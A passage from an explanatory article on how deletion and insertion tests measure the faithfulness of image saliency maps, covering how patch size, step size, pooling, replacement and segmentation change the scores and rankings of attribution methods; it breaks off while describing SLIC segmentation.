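# Patch size, step size and segmentation in faithfulness tests of saliency maps

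## How removing parts of an input tests a saliency map

A saliency map scores each part of a machine learning model's input by how much it contributed to the model's output. Researchers also call it an attribution or a heatmap. For example, an image classifier takes a photograph and returns a probability for every class it has learned. A saliency map for the class "cow" gives each pixel a score, usually shown as a coloured layer over the photograph. For a text classifier, the parts are words or pieces of words.

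The algorithms that compute these scores are called attribution methods. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use the network's internals, while LIME and RISE repeatedly hide parts of the input and record the output. Two methods often disagree about the same photograph and model, so anyone who wants to rely on a map needs a measure of its faithfulness, meaning how well its scores reflect what the model relied on.

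There are usually no correct scores to check a saliency map against. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, note that no "perfect" scores exist to serve as ground truth. If we already knew the right score for every pixel, we would not need an attribution method.

Comparing a saliency map with a human-drawn outline measures how well the map locates the object, which may differ from what the classifier relied on. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a correct map highlights the road, but a comparison with a box around the car marks the map down for it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives a clearer example with handwritten digits. For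 an image of a 3, some of the blank pixels received high scores because strokes on the left side would make the digit an 8. When the researchers inverted the highest-scoring blank pixels, the model's score for "3" fell fast and the digit turned into an 8. A comparison that rewarded only inked pixels would have counted that map as wrong.

One way around the problem is to build data about which more is known. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, made a synthetic image set that lets experimenters remove individual parts of an object. This helps with models that work on those images, but much less with an X-ray classifier. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, still describe verifying attribution maps as an open research question.

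The removal test doesn't require knowing in advance which parts of an input matter. It measures how the model's output changes when parts are removed. If the prediction depended on the top-scored parts, removing them should sharply lower the prediction score, and removing the bottom-scored parts should have little effect.

### The procedure

In this example, a photograph of a cow is divided into four vertical strips. From left to right, they show the cow's head, a fence post in front of the cow, the cow's flank, and grass. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are those of a real test.

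1. Score the units. A unit is the smallest thing the tester removes as a whole, here a strip. Suppose the saliency map gives the head 0.50, the post 0.05, the flank 0.30 and the grass 0.15.
2. Sort them. From high to low the order is head, flank, grass, post.
3. Remove the first unit. Most image networks accept only a complete picture, so "removing" means overwriting the strip with something meant to carry no information, such as a flat grey. This filler is the replacement.
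4. Run the model on the damaged picture and record its score for the original class. Then remove the next unit and run the model again, until nothing is left or the tester decides to stop.
5. Plot the recorded scores against the share of the input removed.
6. Reduce the curve to one number, most often the area under it (AUC).

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) write the removal as a recursion in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. Let x be the input, r₁, r₂, … the locations in sorted order, and g the operation that removes one location. Then x⁽⁰⁾ = x and x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ). The curve consists of the model's scores f(x⁽⁰⁾), f(x⁽¹⁾), f(x⁽²⁾) and so on.

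For the cow, the results might look like this, with the opposite removal order in the last row:

| Share of the picture removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, flank, grass, post | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Post, grass, flank, head | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.32 for the first order and 0.68 for the second. Neither area means much alone, because some classifiers lose confidence as soon as anything is missing, which gives every map a small area. Testers therefore add a random baseline, the curve from removing units in random order, and measure how much each map improves on it. Samek and colleagues found that on one of their three photograph collections, maps built from the network's partial derivatives did worse than random order.

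A single score also doesn't show the shape of the curve. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of the field, compared three methods. Integrated gradients produced by far the steepest initial drop, but its curve then flattened. Whether such a map scores better than one with a steadier decline depends on how much of the curve the tester includes in the score.

### Two orders and two directions

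Removing the highest-scored units first is called "most relevant first" (MoRF). A good map makes the curve fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Removing the lowest-scored units first is called "least relevant first" (LeRF). In this order, a good map keeps the curve high for as long as possible, so a larger area is better. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) call these orders MIF and LIF, with "influential" in place of "relevant".

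The two orders test different parts of a map. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, keeps a catalogue of evaluation methods that links MoRF to correctness (whether the model needed the highlighted parts) and LeRF to completeness (whether the highlighted parts are enough to sustain the prediction). A map can do well on one and badly on the other. Blücher and colleagues subtract the MoRF area from the LeRF area, which gives 0.36 in the cow example. A map with random scores gets zero on average, whatever replaces the removed parts.

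Deletion removes units from the intact input, while insertion starts with every unit replaced and restores the originals. Both usually start with the most relevant units according to the map, so a good map has a low deletion curve and a high insertion curve.

The four combinations amount to only two distinct tests. For an input with n units, inserting the k most relevant units into an emptied input gives the same picture as deleting the n − k least relevant units from the full input. Both leave those k units intact, with the replacement everywhere else. In the cow example, inserting the head and then the flank gives a picture of head and flank on grey, and so does deleting the post and then the grass. The model's score is 0.80 either way. The curve for inserting the most relevant units first is therefore the LeRF deletion curve read from right to left, and the areas under the two curves are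 equal. By the same argument, inserting the least relevant units first gives the MoRF deletion curve in reverse.

Gevaert and colleagues state the equality for curves that run over the whole input. If a tester instead stops after 20% of the units, LeRF deletion uses pictures that are at least 80% intact and insertion uses pictures that are at most 20% intact, so the two curves have no picture in common. The step sizes also have to match, so that both curves include the same mixtures of original and filler. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attribution for video models, reports insertion and MoRF deletion but leaves out LeRF deletion, because LeRF deletion retains the same regions as insertion at the complementary fraction.

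The replacement must also be the same for deletion and insertion, and in practice it often isn't. Petsiuk and colleagues delete pixels by setting them to a constant but insert them into a blurred copy of the photograph, partly because a classifier can classify a sharp-edged oval on a blank canvas as a balloon. Their insertion score is therefore not equivalent to a LeRF deletion score.

The word "deletion" can also mislead, because the removal order differs between papers. In the formulas of Møller and colleagues, the deletion curve drops the lowest-ranked features first and keeps the top-ranked ones, which is the reverse of the order in *RISE*. The curve's height is one minus the similarity to the original output, so a low area is still good. Comparing deletion scores across papers therefore requires checking the removal order first.

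### From flipped pixels to deletion curves

The test began with single pixels. Bach and colleagues used digit images in which white had the value −1 and black the value 1, so they could "flip" a pixel by multiplying it by −1. They compared flipping the highest-scored pixels first with flipping pixels whose scores were near zero and with flipping pixels at random. Averaged over all ten digits, the score for the true digit fell quickly when they flipped the highest-scored pixels first and much more slowly when they started with the near-zero pixels. In their illustrated examples, they flipped 1% of the pixels at a time until the predicted digit changed. Many researchers still call the whole family of tests "pixel flipping".

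Flipping pixel values suits images of digits because nearly every pixel is close to pure black or white. Bach and colleagues expected photographs to need a different method, since a grey box hides a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

Samek and colleagues extended the test to photographs later the same year. Their framework allows any set of locations and any way of destroying information. In their experiments, they filled non-overlapping squares of 9 by 9 pixels, each 0.157% of the image, with random values, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of the random draws. This increased the unit from one pixel to 81. They compared three attribution methods with a random order on 5,040 images from each of three collections, and summarized the results with the AOPC, the average drop from the starting score along the curve, where larger is better. LRP did best on all three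 collections.

Petsiuk and colleagues returned to removing pixels, continued until none were left, added the insertion curve and gave the two scores the names still used today, deletion and insertion. For the image classifier ResNet50, their own method had a deletion area of 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. These gaps are small. A change of settings could swap LIME and Grad-CAM by shifting their areas by less than 0.002 relative to each other.

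The test is still routinely used. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a paper on a newer type of vision model, compares methods on 1,000 images in both removal orders. Its main results use the mean colour, fixed in advance, to replace the removed parts, and a second run uses blur.

### The settings a tester has to fix

"Area under the deletion curve" thus names a family of tests. To get one particular test, somebody has to choose:

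- the unit, which may be a pixel, a square patch, an irregular image segment, a word or a video frame;
- the segmentation, if the units are segments: which algorithm draws the borders, and how many segments it makes;
- the step size, meaning how many units go between two runs of the model;
- the stopping point;
- the formula that turns the curve into a number;
- the replacement.

The list should also include the removal order and the output that the tester records, which may be a probability or the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Published tests differ on nearly every item. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which introduces a method for finding the pixels that suffice for a prediction, covers every item in its description of the deletion test.

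| | Samek and colleagues | Petsiuk and colleagues (deletion) | *What Pixels Are Enough?* | Trędowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 9 × 9 patch | pixel | pixel | video frame, patch, or patch at one moment |
| Order | MoRF | MoRF | LeRF | MoRF, plus insertion |
| Step size | one patch | N pixels, for the tester to choose | about 0.7% of pixels | 1/16 of the units |
| Stopping point | 100 patches | empty image | 90% removed | 14/16 removed |
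| Number | average drop | area under the curve | area by the trapezoidal rule | insertion area minus deletion area |
| Replacement | random values | zero | mean colour | clip mean, or leaving the units out |

### Why the unit and the step size are different kinds of choice

The unit and the step size both make a test coarser or finer, but their effects on the test are quite different, as the cow example shows. They are easy to confuse because both can reduce the number of model runs by the same amount. Switching from single pixels to blocks of 81 cuts the runs by the same factor as removing 81 single pixels per step instead of one.

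Suppose the tester increases the step size, removing two strips between runs instead of one. The order is still head, flank, grass, post. The model's score is 0.90 on the full picture, 0.20 on the picture without head and flank, and 0.05 on the empty picture. All three points are on the original curve, but the area comes out at 0.34 instead of 0.32 because straight lines between fewer points follow the bend less closely.

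If the unit is doubled, each pair of neighbouring strips in the same picture becomes one wide strip. Gevaert and colleagues and Blücher and colleagues both follow the common rule of averaging the pixel scores inside each unit. Head and post together get 0.275 and flank and grass get 0.225, so head and post are removed first. The post, which had the lowest score of the four narrow strips, is now removed before the flank, which had the second highest. Halfway through, the picture shows flank and grass, a combination that neither removal order of the four narrow strips produces. If the model gives that picture 0.45, the area is 0.46.

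Both coarser tests used the same saliency map and model, ran the model three times, and removed half of the picture per step. The area was 0.34 in one test and 0.46 in the other only because they removed different halves first.

A large step size causes sampling error, which shrinks with more model runs. Møller and colleagues prove a version of this for points drawn at random along the insertion curve. The average over these points equals the full area in expectation, and the probability of missing it by more than a given amount falls as the number of points grows. Evenly spaced steps lack that guarantee, but they also sample a fixed curve. This assumes that the tester computes the scores once, on the intact input, and that the replacement depends only on which units are missing, not on how many the tester removes at once.

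More runs do not remove the effect of changing the unit, because the test now follows a different curve. Even where the removal order stays the same, the altered images differ. Blücher and colleagues point out that a single pixel shares much of its information with its neighbours, so scattered holes and solid ones can affect a model differently even when the same share of the image is removed. Gevaert and colleagues expect different units to favour different methods. A method that finds the few pixels whose loss hurts the network most may score very well on pixel deletion but less well when whole segments are removed, and the reverse may hold for a method that finds the right regions.

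## Choosing between single pixels and square patches

Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. A tester can remove the 50,176 pixels individually or in squares, for example 784 squares of 8 by 8 pixels or 256 of 14 by 14. Larger units require fewer model runs, but they also change the deletion score in three ways. First, removing a whole square can lose a lot of information, while removing one pixel loses little because its neighbours carry much the same information. Second, solid square holes make a picture less unlike the training images than scattered single-pixel holes do. Third, the tester has to combine the pixel scores inside each square, which can change the removal order, as it did with the cow's strips.

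### Redundant pixels and scattered holes

Because single pixels are redundant, Blücher and colleagues remove pixels in groups. A missing 16 by 16 square is harder to fill in from its surroundings than a single pixel, because it may have contained a whole feature, such as an eye.

*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) measured importance by removing patches of various sizes and found that removing one pixel was enough to affect the prediction, although the researchers had expected no effect. Networks are thus more sensitive to single-pixel deletion than the redundancy between neighbouring pixels would suggest. If redundancy alone determined the result, deletion curves would stay high until whole neighbourhoods were missing.

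A network can also respond to the edges and texture that removal introduces rather than to the missing content. A grey pixel on brown hide has a sharp edge on all four sides, and thousands of them form a texture that photographs don't have. Removing 256 isolated pixels creates 1,024 pixel-lengths of artificial edge, compared with 64 when the same number of pixels is removed as one 16 by 16 square.

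In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) removed pixels from ImageNet photographs and tracked the accuracy and predicted scores of VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Both fell faster when they removed pixels in random order than when they followed the order of a Grad-CAM map. Wang and Wang reject the literal reading of this result, that random scores explain VGG-16 better than Grad-CAM does. The shape of the holes explains the result better. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so removing their top pixels leaves a solid hole, whereas random removal scatters small holes across the whole picture.

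*Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) also reports that scattered noise distorted predictions more than changes concentrated in one region did. Some maps that clustered on the centre of a face scored badly because removing that area left the predicted class unchanged. The researchers switched to inserting regions. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) keeps pixel removal but starts with the lowest-scored pixels (LeRF), arguing that starting with the highest-scored ones (MoRF) is more likely to produce artefacts. But reversing the order doesn't remove the bias. If speckled holes lower the model's score too quickly, a speckled map looks too good under MoRF and too bad under LeRF.

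Single pixels can also make it hard to tell methods apart. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) hid random sets of pixels, summed the map's scores for those pixels, and correlated this sum with the drop in the model's output. They used 100 random sets for each set size on 1,000 images. With single pixels, the correlations for all methods on ResNet-50 lay in the lowest tenth of the scale. With tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, they rose to about 30% of the scale. This is probably because random sets of single pixels are nearly interchangeable, as each covers about the same share of every object. Random sets of tiles differ more, because one set may cover the cow's head and another may miss it.

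### How pooling changes the removal order

For example, a model might score a four-pixel picture by adding up the pixels' contributions. This model has no redundancy and its score doesn't depend on the shape of holes, so only the removal order can affect the result. The intact picture scores 10, and removing a pixel subtracts its contribution.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
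| True contribution | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Score from method A | 9 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Score from method B | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |

Suppose the tester removes single pixels, highest score first. Method A's order is 1, 3, 4, 2, and the model's output goes 10, 6, 3, 0, 0. Method B's order is 3, 4, 1, 2, and the output goes 10, 7, 4, 0, 0. Dividing by 10 and averaging the five values gives a mean deletion score of 0.38 for A and 0.42 for B. Lower is better, so A does better than B, and no order would score lower than A's.

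Suppose the units are two patches, one with pixels 1 and 2 and the other with pixels 3 and 4. Method A's scores add up to 9 and 7, so the first patch is removed first and the output falls from 10 to 6 to 0. Method B's scores add up to 3 and 6.5, so the second patch is removed first and the output falls from 10 to 4 to 0. The mean is 0.53 for A and 0.47 for B, so B does better. Random removal averages 0.50 in both tests. Method A has dropped from the best possible result to worse than random, although neither its map nor the model has changed.

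The single-pixel test uses only the ranking of the scores. Method A's score of 9 for pixel 1 is far too high, but pixel 1 belongs at the top anyway, so the error doesn't change the result. In the patch test, the same error inflates the score of the whole first patch. A's scores therefore rank that patch as more important, although it contributes only 4 of the 10 points. Both test results are correct, because a map can rank single pixels correctly and still rank patches incorrectly.

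Real maps contain errors of this kind. Schulz and colleagues measured the share of a map's total score that fell inside a box around the object. Plain gradients scored best on ResNet-50 because a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum. They discarded that measure and counted top-ranked pixels inside the box instead. Their removal test still ranks tiles by summed scores, so a single extreme pixel can move its tile to the top of the ranking.

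When scores are signed, positive and negative values inside a patch can cancel. This is correct for the additive model above, because removing two pixels that contribute +5 and −5 changes nothing, so the patch should score zero. A gradient's sign, however, shows whether a slightly higher pixel value would raise or lower the output. Two pixels with gradients of +5 and −5 both affect the output strongly, but their sum gives the patch the same rank as one whose pixels all have zero gradient.

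In the removal test of Schulz and colleagues, where random scores get 0, signed gradients got between 0.001 and 0.005, while Saliency, which takes their absolute values, got between 0.287 and 0.362. Pooling may not account for the whole gap, because sorting pixels by signed gradient puts sensitive pixels at both ends of the list even without patches. Schulz and colleagues did not run this test with single pixels.

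Blücher and colleagues found a similar effect for input-times-gradient, which multiplies each pixel value by its gradient. Taking absolute values raised the method's score from 0.05 to 0.19. The same change made almost no difference for integrated gradients (0.23 to 0.24). This fits the explanation above, since the values that integrated gradients assigns to pixels add up to a difference in the model's output, and their signs are closer to real contributions.

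Taking absolute values can also do harm. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) shows a photograph of an elephant and a zebra. For the class "tusker", its method gives the elephant positive scores and the zebra negative scores. With absolute values, the zebra could be among the first things removed, although removing it should help the elephant's class. Testers who take absolute values also need to say whether they do so before or after pooling, because the patch with +5 and −5 scores 10 in the first case and 0 in the second.

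### The same maps with two tile sizes

Schulz and colleagues ran their removal test with tiles of 8 by 8 and 14 by 14 pixels, on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, using the full ImageNet validation set. They replaced tiles with a constant value, once starting with the most relevant (MoRF) and once with the least relevant (LeRF), and computed the area between the two curves. A larger area is better. They rescaled the curves so that 1 is the model's average output on intact images and 0 is its average output on fully degraded ones.

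The paper's own method, IBA (information bottleneck attribution), adds noise inside the network and measures how much information each region needs to pass on. The per-sample version optimizes the noise for each image, and a parameter β, given here relative to the layer size k, controls how much information gets through. The readout version trains a second network to predict the noise. The table gives most of the paper's results.

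| Method | ResNet-50, 8 × 8 | ResNet-50, 14 × 14 | VGG-16, 8 × 8 | VGG-16, 14 × 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA per-sample, β = 1/k | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.583 |
| IBA per-sample, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| IBA readout | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.536 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.493 |
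| LRP, α = 1 | – | – | 0.471 | 0.486 |
| LRP, α = 0 | – | – | 0.462 | 0.467 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.502 | 0.438 | 0.455 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 |
| Saliency | 0.287 | 0.305 | 0.326 | 0.362 |
| Occlusion, 14 × 14 | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.402 | 0.404 |
| Occlusion, 8 × 8 | 0.162 | 0.130 | 0.267 | 0.258 |
| Gradient, signed | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

On ResNet-50, the top-ranked method changes with tile size. Guided Grad-CAM ranks third with 8 by 8 tiles, just behind two versions of IBA, and first with 14 by 14 tiles. Grad-CAM and the readout version of IBA are level with the small tiles, and Grad-CAM is slightly ahead with the large ones. On VGG-16, the same method ranks first with both sizes, but with the larger tiles the readout version of IBA moves above Grad-CAM, and guided backpropagation moves above both versions of LRP.

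All other pairs keep their order. Counting two methods that the table leaves out, five of 198 pairs swap, and the methods in each of those pairs scored within 0.02 of each other with the small tiles. Changing the tile size therefore only reordered methods with close scores, but papers often focus on such close comparisons. For example, someone promoting IBA over Guided Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 would prefer the 8 by 8 result. Schulz and colleagues published results for both tile sizes and called the two methods comparable on ResNet-50. They had also chosen IBA's settings by searching for the best score on this same kind of test, so IBA's lead elsewhere deserves some caution.

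The larger tiles mainly helped methods that produce fine-grained, noisy maps. Saliency, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation gained between 0.017 and 0.036, while Grad-CAM and per-sample IBA, which produce smooth maps, barely changed. Pooling over more pixels probably averages out noise, which helps only noisy maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a fine map by a smooth one, and its gains of 0.012 and 0.021 lie in between. The readout version of IBA doesn't fit the pattern, since it gained nothing on ResNet-50 and 0.046 on VGG-16, the largest change of all.

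A 14 by 14 tile has only about three times the area of an 8 by 8 tile. Most pairs are stable over this range, but that is weak evidence that they would remain stable in a move from single pixels to patches of 2,000 pixels.

### The number of units and the replacement

Blücher and colleagues covered a wider range. Their benchmark divided images into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 superpixels, which for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels means roughly 2,000 pixels per unit at one end and 10 at the other. To judge a setting without involving any attribution method, they used a reliability score based on random removal. For one random order, they average the model's probability for the original class over all removal steps. They then average over many random orders. The result is the area under the random baseline:

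R is the average, over random orders π of the units, of (1/n) · Σₛ f(x with only the first s units of π intact), where s runs from 0 to n.

The R-OMS ("reference out-of-model-scope") score is high when the model still recognizes the picture with random parts missing. A low score suggests that the altered pictures confuse the model, in which case a falling curve is weak evidence of which parts mattered.

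The best number of units depended on the replacement. Blücher and colleagues tried three simple replacements: the mean colour of the dataset, a colour drawn from the picture, and content from a random training image. All three were more reliable with a few large units. Removing half of an animal picture in large pieces leaves large pieces that may show a complete head or leg, whereas removing the same area in 10-pixel pieces interrupts every part of the animal.

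Inpainting, which fills a hole to match its surroundings, showed the opposite trend. Blücher and colleagues used a classical algorithm from the image-processing library OpenCV (cv2) and a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and both were more reliable with many small units. Filling a gap three pixels wide takes little more than continuing the colours on either side, while a gap 45 pixels wide requires generating plausible new content, such as part of a cow.

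When inpainted units are small, a high reliability score may mean that little information was removed, because the algorithm can reconstruct each missing piece from its neighbours. Blücher and colleagues describe the score as tracking how much information about the original image the model can still access. Speckled maps have an advantage in the MoRF order with grey filler, because scattered holes do extra damage, but inpainting should turn this into a disadvantage. Scattered holes do almost no damage once they are inpainted, so only a map that concentrates its top scores in one area can make the curve fall early.

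The random baseline R also limits how much a map can improve on random removal. The limit is R in the MoRF order, because no curve can fall below zero, and 1 − R in the LeRF order. With grey filler, switching from large to small units lowers R, which leaves less room for MoRF scores to differ and more room for LeRF scores to differ. Across 40 combinations of settings, the gaps between the methods' curves followed this pattern. Their correlation with R was 0.88 for MoRF and −0.92 for LeRF.

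The right patch size can also depend on how the model was trained. Blücher and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet50 with the same architecture. One was trained on heavily altered images, and it kept predicting the right class even when flat colour covered much of the picture. Overall, the replacement affected reliability most, followed by the number of units and the model, while the shape of the superpixels had the least effect.

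### Comparing coarse maps with fine ones

Attribution methods differ in the resolution of their maps. Gradient methods score every pixel. Grad-CAM scores each cell in the grid of the last convolutional layer. For ResNet-50, this grid has 7 by 7 cells, each corresponding to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Many methods for vision transformers give one score to each of the model's patches. To test these maps side by side, researchers have to enlarge the coarse ones or shrink the fine ones.

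*DAVE* (2026), which presents a pixel-level method for vision transformers, tests patch-level maps by deleting pixels. It first enlarges the maps by bilinear interpolation, which blends the scores of neighbouring cells. The enlarged map ranks every pixel, but the original method never compared pixels within a cell. The order in which a Grad-CAM cell's 1,024 pixels are removed therefore depends only on the interpolation. If a cell has a high score and its right-hand neighbour a low one, the pixels between the two centres are removed from left to right, whatever the picture shows there.

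In a small demonstration on one photograph of a dog and a cat, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) sums pixel-level scores within each cell of a vision transformer's 14 by 14 patch grid "for fair comparison across methods". All maps then have the same resolution, but summing can make scores cancel out or produce extreme values. Only the pixel-level maps face these risks, because the coarse maps are tested unchanged.

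Either choice affects the test result, and the better one depends on how the saliency map will be used. A doctor who wants to know which region of an X-ray drove a diagnosis needs the regions to be ranked correctly, and pooling tests that. An engineer looking for a watermark a few pixels wide needs the individual pixels to be ranked correctly.

The random baseline also has a resolution. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruned vision transformers, compares each map with a uniformly random map on the same image, adding or removing 224 pixels per step. For the unpruned model, the insertion area was 0.20 larger than with random maps. If the random maps score each pixel independently, part of this gain may come from texture, because such maps produce speckled pictures while enlarged patch-level maps produce solid regions. In deletion, the difference in texture puts the real map at a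 disadvantage, as Wang and Wang's Grad-CAM result illustrates. A tester can avoid the problem by drawing the random scores on the same coarse grid as the real map and enlarging them in the same way.

### Patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that the network processes as one item. The common model ViT-B/16 uses squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 tokens for a standard picture. These squares are a natural unit for the tester to remove. Removing 196 pixels, or 0.4% of the picture, alters every token if one pixel is taken from each square, but only one token if all the pixels are in the same square.

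Transformers can also process a picture with some tokens left out, so the tester needs no filler. Blücher and colleagues found that leaving tokens out gave reliability scores close to those for diffusion inpainting.

Su and Luo test their method, BiCAM, by setting the 196 patches of ViT-B/16 to zero one at a time. BiCAM computes one signed score per patch, so the test doesn't cancel positive scores against negative ones within a patch. On ImageNet, BiCAM had a LeRF area of 0.548, against 0.530 for the earlier method AGCAM, where higher is better. In the MoRF order, where lower is better, AGCAM was slightly ahead with 0.161 against 0.165. Using the same patches for both methods therefore doesn't settle which is better. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies patch-like units to models that answer questions about pictures. It ranks image tokens by the absolute value of their scores, alters the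 corresponding pixels, and has the model re-encode the changed picture at each step.

Even when the unit matches the token, a patch's score may reflect evidence from elsewhere in the picture. A transformer's attention mixes information across the picture, so after a few layers the token for the cow's ear also contains information about the rest of the cow. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured this in classifiers that justify their decisions by pointing to parts of an object. When they covered a part with the mean colour, it kept 75% to 95% of its original evidence in existing models, but only 3% in their own model, which encodes each part separately. Their model's explanations also predicted the effect of removing a part better, with a rank correlation of 0.94 against at most 0.34 for the other models. These classifiers are a special type, but any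 score read from a late-layer token could have the same problem. A poor result in a patch deletion test may therefore reveal a real fault in the map.

Two projects from 2026 train a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores, using different units for training. In *Learn to Rank*, by Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), the network outputs a score for every pixel but is not trained on single pixels. They argue that it could otherwise learn to exploit fine-grained artefacts that target weaknesses of the model under study. Instead, they average the scores over a grid, remove whole cells, and vary the grid at random between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28 cells.

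Schinagl and colleagues' maps did better than patch-level maps on deletion, by a wider margin when the model's patches were larger. With ViT-B/16, their deletion area was 0.138, against 0.142 for TIS, the best patch-level method. With ViT-B/32, whose patches have four times the area, it was 0.147 against 0.170. TIS did better on insertion with both models (0.638 against 0.611 with ViT-B/16, and 0.609 against 0.565 with ViT-B/32), although a few extra optimization steps per image closed most or all of the gap. They attribute their results to maps that follow object outlines more precisely. But better outlines should help insertion too, so some of the deletion advantage may come from the extra damage that finely shaped holes do.

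Møller and colleagues train their method, Ra-NEM, on single pixels. It had the highest insertion-minus-deletion score on a vision transformer and on the convolutional networks ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but came fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. They suggest that smooth, connected maps such as those from RISE may suit VGG16 and ResNet50 but work less well for models that process patches, including ConvNeXt. Ra-NEM's first place on ResNet50 doesn't fit this idea very well. Ra-NEM may also have scored well partly because it was trained on the same kind of pixel removal that the test used.

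### Do methods gain from using the test's own units?

Some attribution methods also remove parts of the input, so they need a unit of removal. If the test uses the same unit, these methods may have an advantage over methods that score pixels. This could affect the final comparison by Blücher and colleagues, who divided each image into 25 superpixels, filled removed ones with the cv2 algorithm and measured the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves for ResNet50.

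| Method | Scores computed for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, cv2 filler | superpixels | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | superpixels | 0.40 |
| LRP | pixels | 0.35 |
| PredDiff, cv2 filler | superpixels | 0.33 |
| Saliency | pixels | 0.25 |
| ArchAttribute, cv2 filler | superpixels | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | pixels | 0.23 |
| Input-times-gradient | pixels | 0.05 (0.19 with absolute values) |

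Blücher and colleagues conclude that removal-based methods are significantly more faithful than pixel-wise ones. They also found that Shapley values benefit from using the same filler as the test. Using a different filler worsened their score by 0.05 to 0.07, but they still beat LRP. However, every version of the Shapley values used the same 25 superpixels as the test, while LRP and the gradient methods computed pixel scores, which the researchers then averaged within each superpixel. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the Shapley values' lead comes from the method itself and how much comes from sharing the test's superpixels.

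Shared units alone don't guarantee a good result, since PredDiff and ArchAttribute also had them but scored below LRP. PredDiff removes one superpixel from the intact picture, and ArchAttribute adds one to an empty picture. A Shapley value instead averages the effect of adding a superpixel over many partly emptied pictures, the kind of picture that makes up most of a deletion curve.

The occlusion results of Schulz and colleagues support the same conclusion. Occlusion covers one square at a time and uses the drop in the model's output as that square's score. In their correlation test with 8 by 8 tiles, occlusion with 8 by 8 squares did perfectly as long as the test hid very few pixels, because its scores are exactly the drops that the test measures. In their removal test, which removes tiles one after another, the same method scored only 0.162 on ResNet-50 with the same tile size. Occlusion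 with 8 by 8 squares and occlusion with 14 by 14 squares each did a little better on tiles of the matching size than on tiles of the other size, but the larger squares gave better maps in both tests.

The size of the square also affects what an occlusion map shows. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the result depends strongly on how many features are removed together, and that the maps focused on the main subject only with larger patches. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution methods respond to their settings, tested a tennis ball 19 pixels wide on a black background and found that the highlighted region grew with the covering square. A test that used squares of the same size as those used to make the map would not reveal that the highlighted region is too large.

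A saliency map may do well in a test because its scores are good or because they were computed on the same units that the test uses. To tell which, one would have to compute the scores on one division of the picture and test them on another, such as a grid shifted by half a cell. Schinagl and colleagues did something close to this when they varied their training grid. For ViT-B/16, training only on a 7 by 7 grid gave an insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.671. Training only on a 28 by 28 grid, whose cells are closer in size to the pixels used in the final test, gave 0.710, and varying the grid size during training gave 0.715.

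## Choosing a segmentation algorithm and the number of segments

Square patches are cut without regard to what the picture shows. One patch may contain half of a cow's ear and a piece of sky, and removing it tests both at once. Segmentation algorithms group neighbouring pixels that look alike, so the ear and the sky are more likely to end up in different segments. Most of these algorithms produce superpixels, small connected groups of pixels that usually cover only part of an object.

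Researchers use segments both to produce saliency maps and to test them. LIME hides random sets of segments and fits a linear model to the outputs, which gives one score per segment. A removal test can use segments to check any map, including one that scores single pixels. The test can use a different segmentation from the one that produced the map, and a good choice for one purpose may be a poor choice for the other.

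### How the algorithms divide a picture

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) starts from a regular grid of centre points. If the tester asks for k segments in a picture of N pixels, the centres lie S = √(N/k) pixels apart, which is about 13 pixels for 300 segments in a 224 by 224 picture. Each pixel joins the nearest centre, each centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the two steps repeat until the centres barely move. Stray pixels that have lost contact with their segment then join a neighbouring one. "Nearest" refers to both colour and position. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, give the distance as

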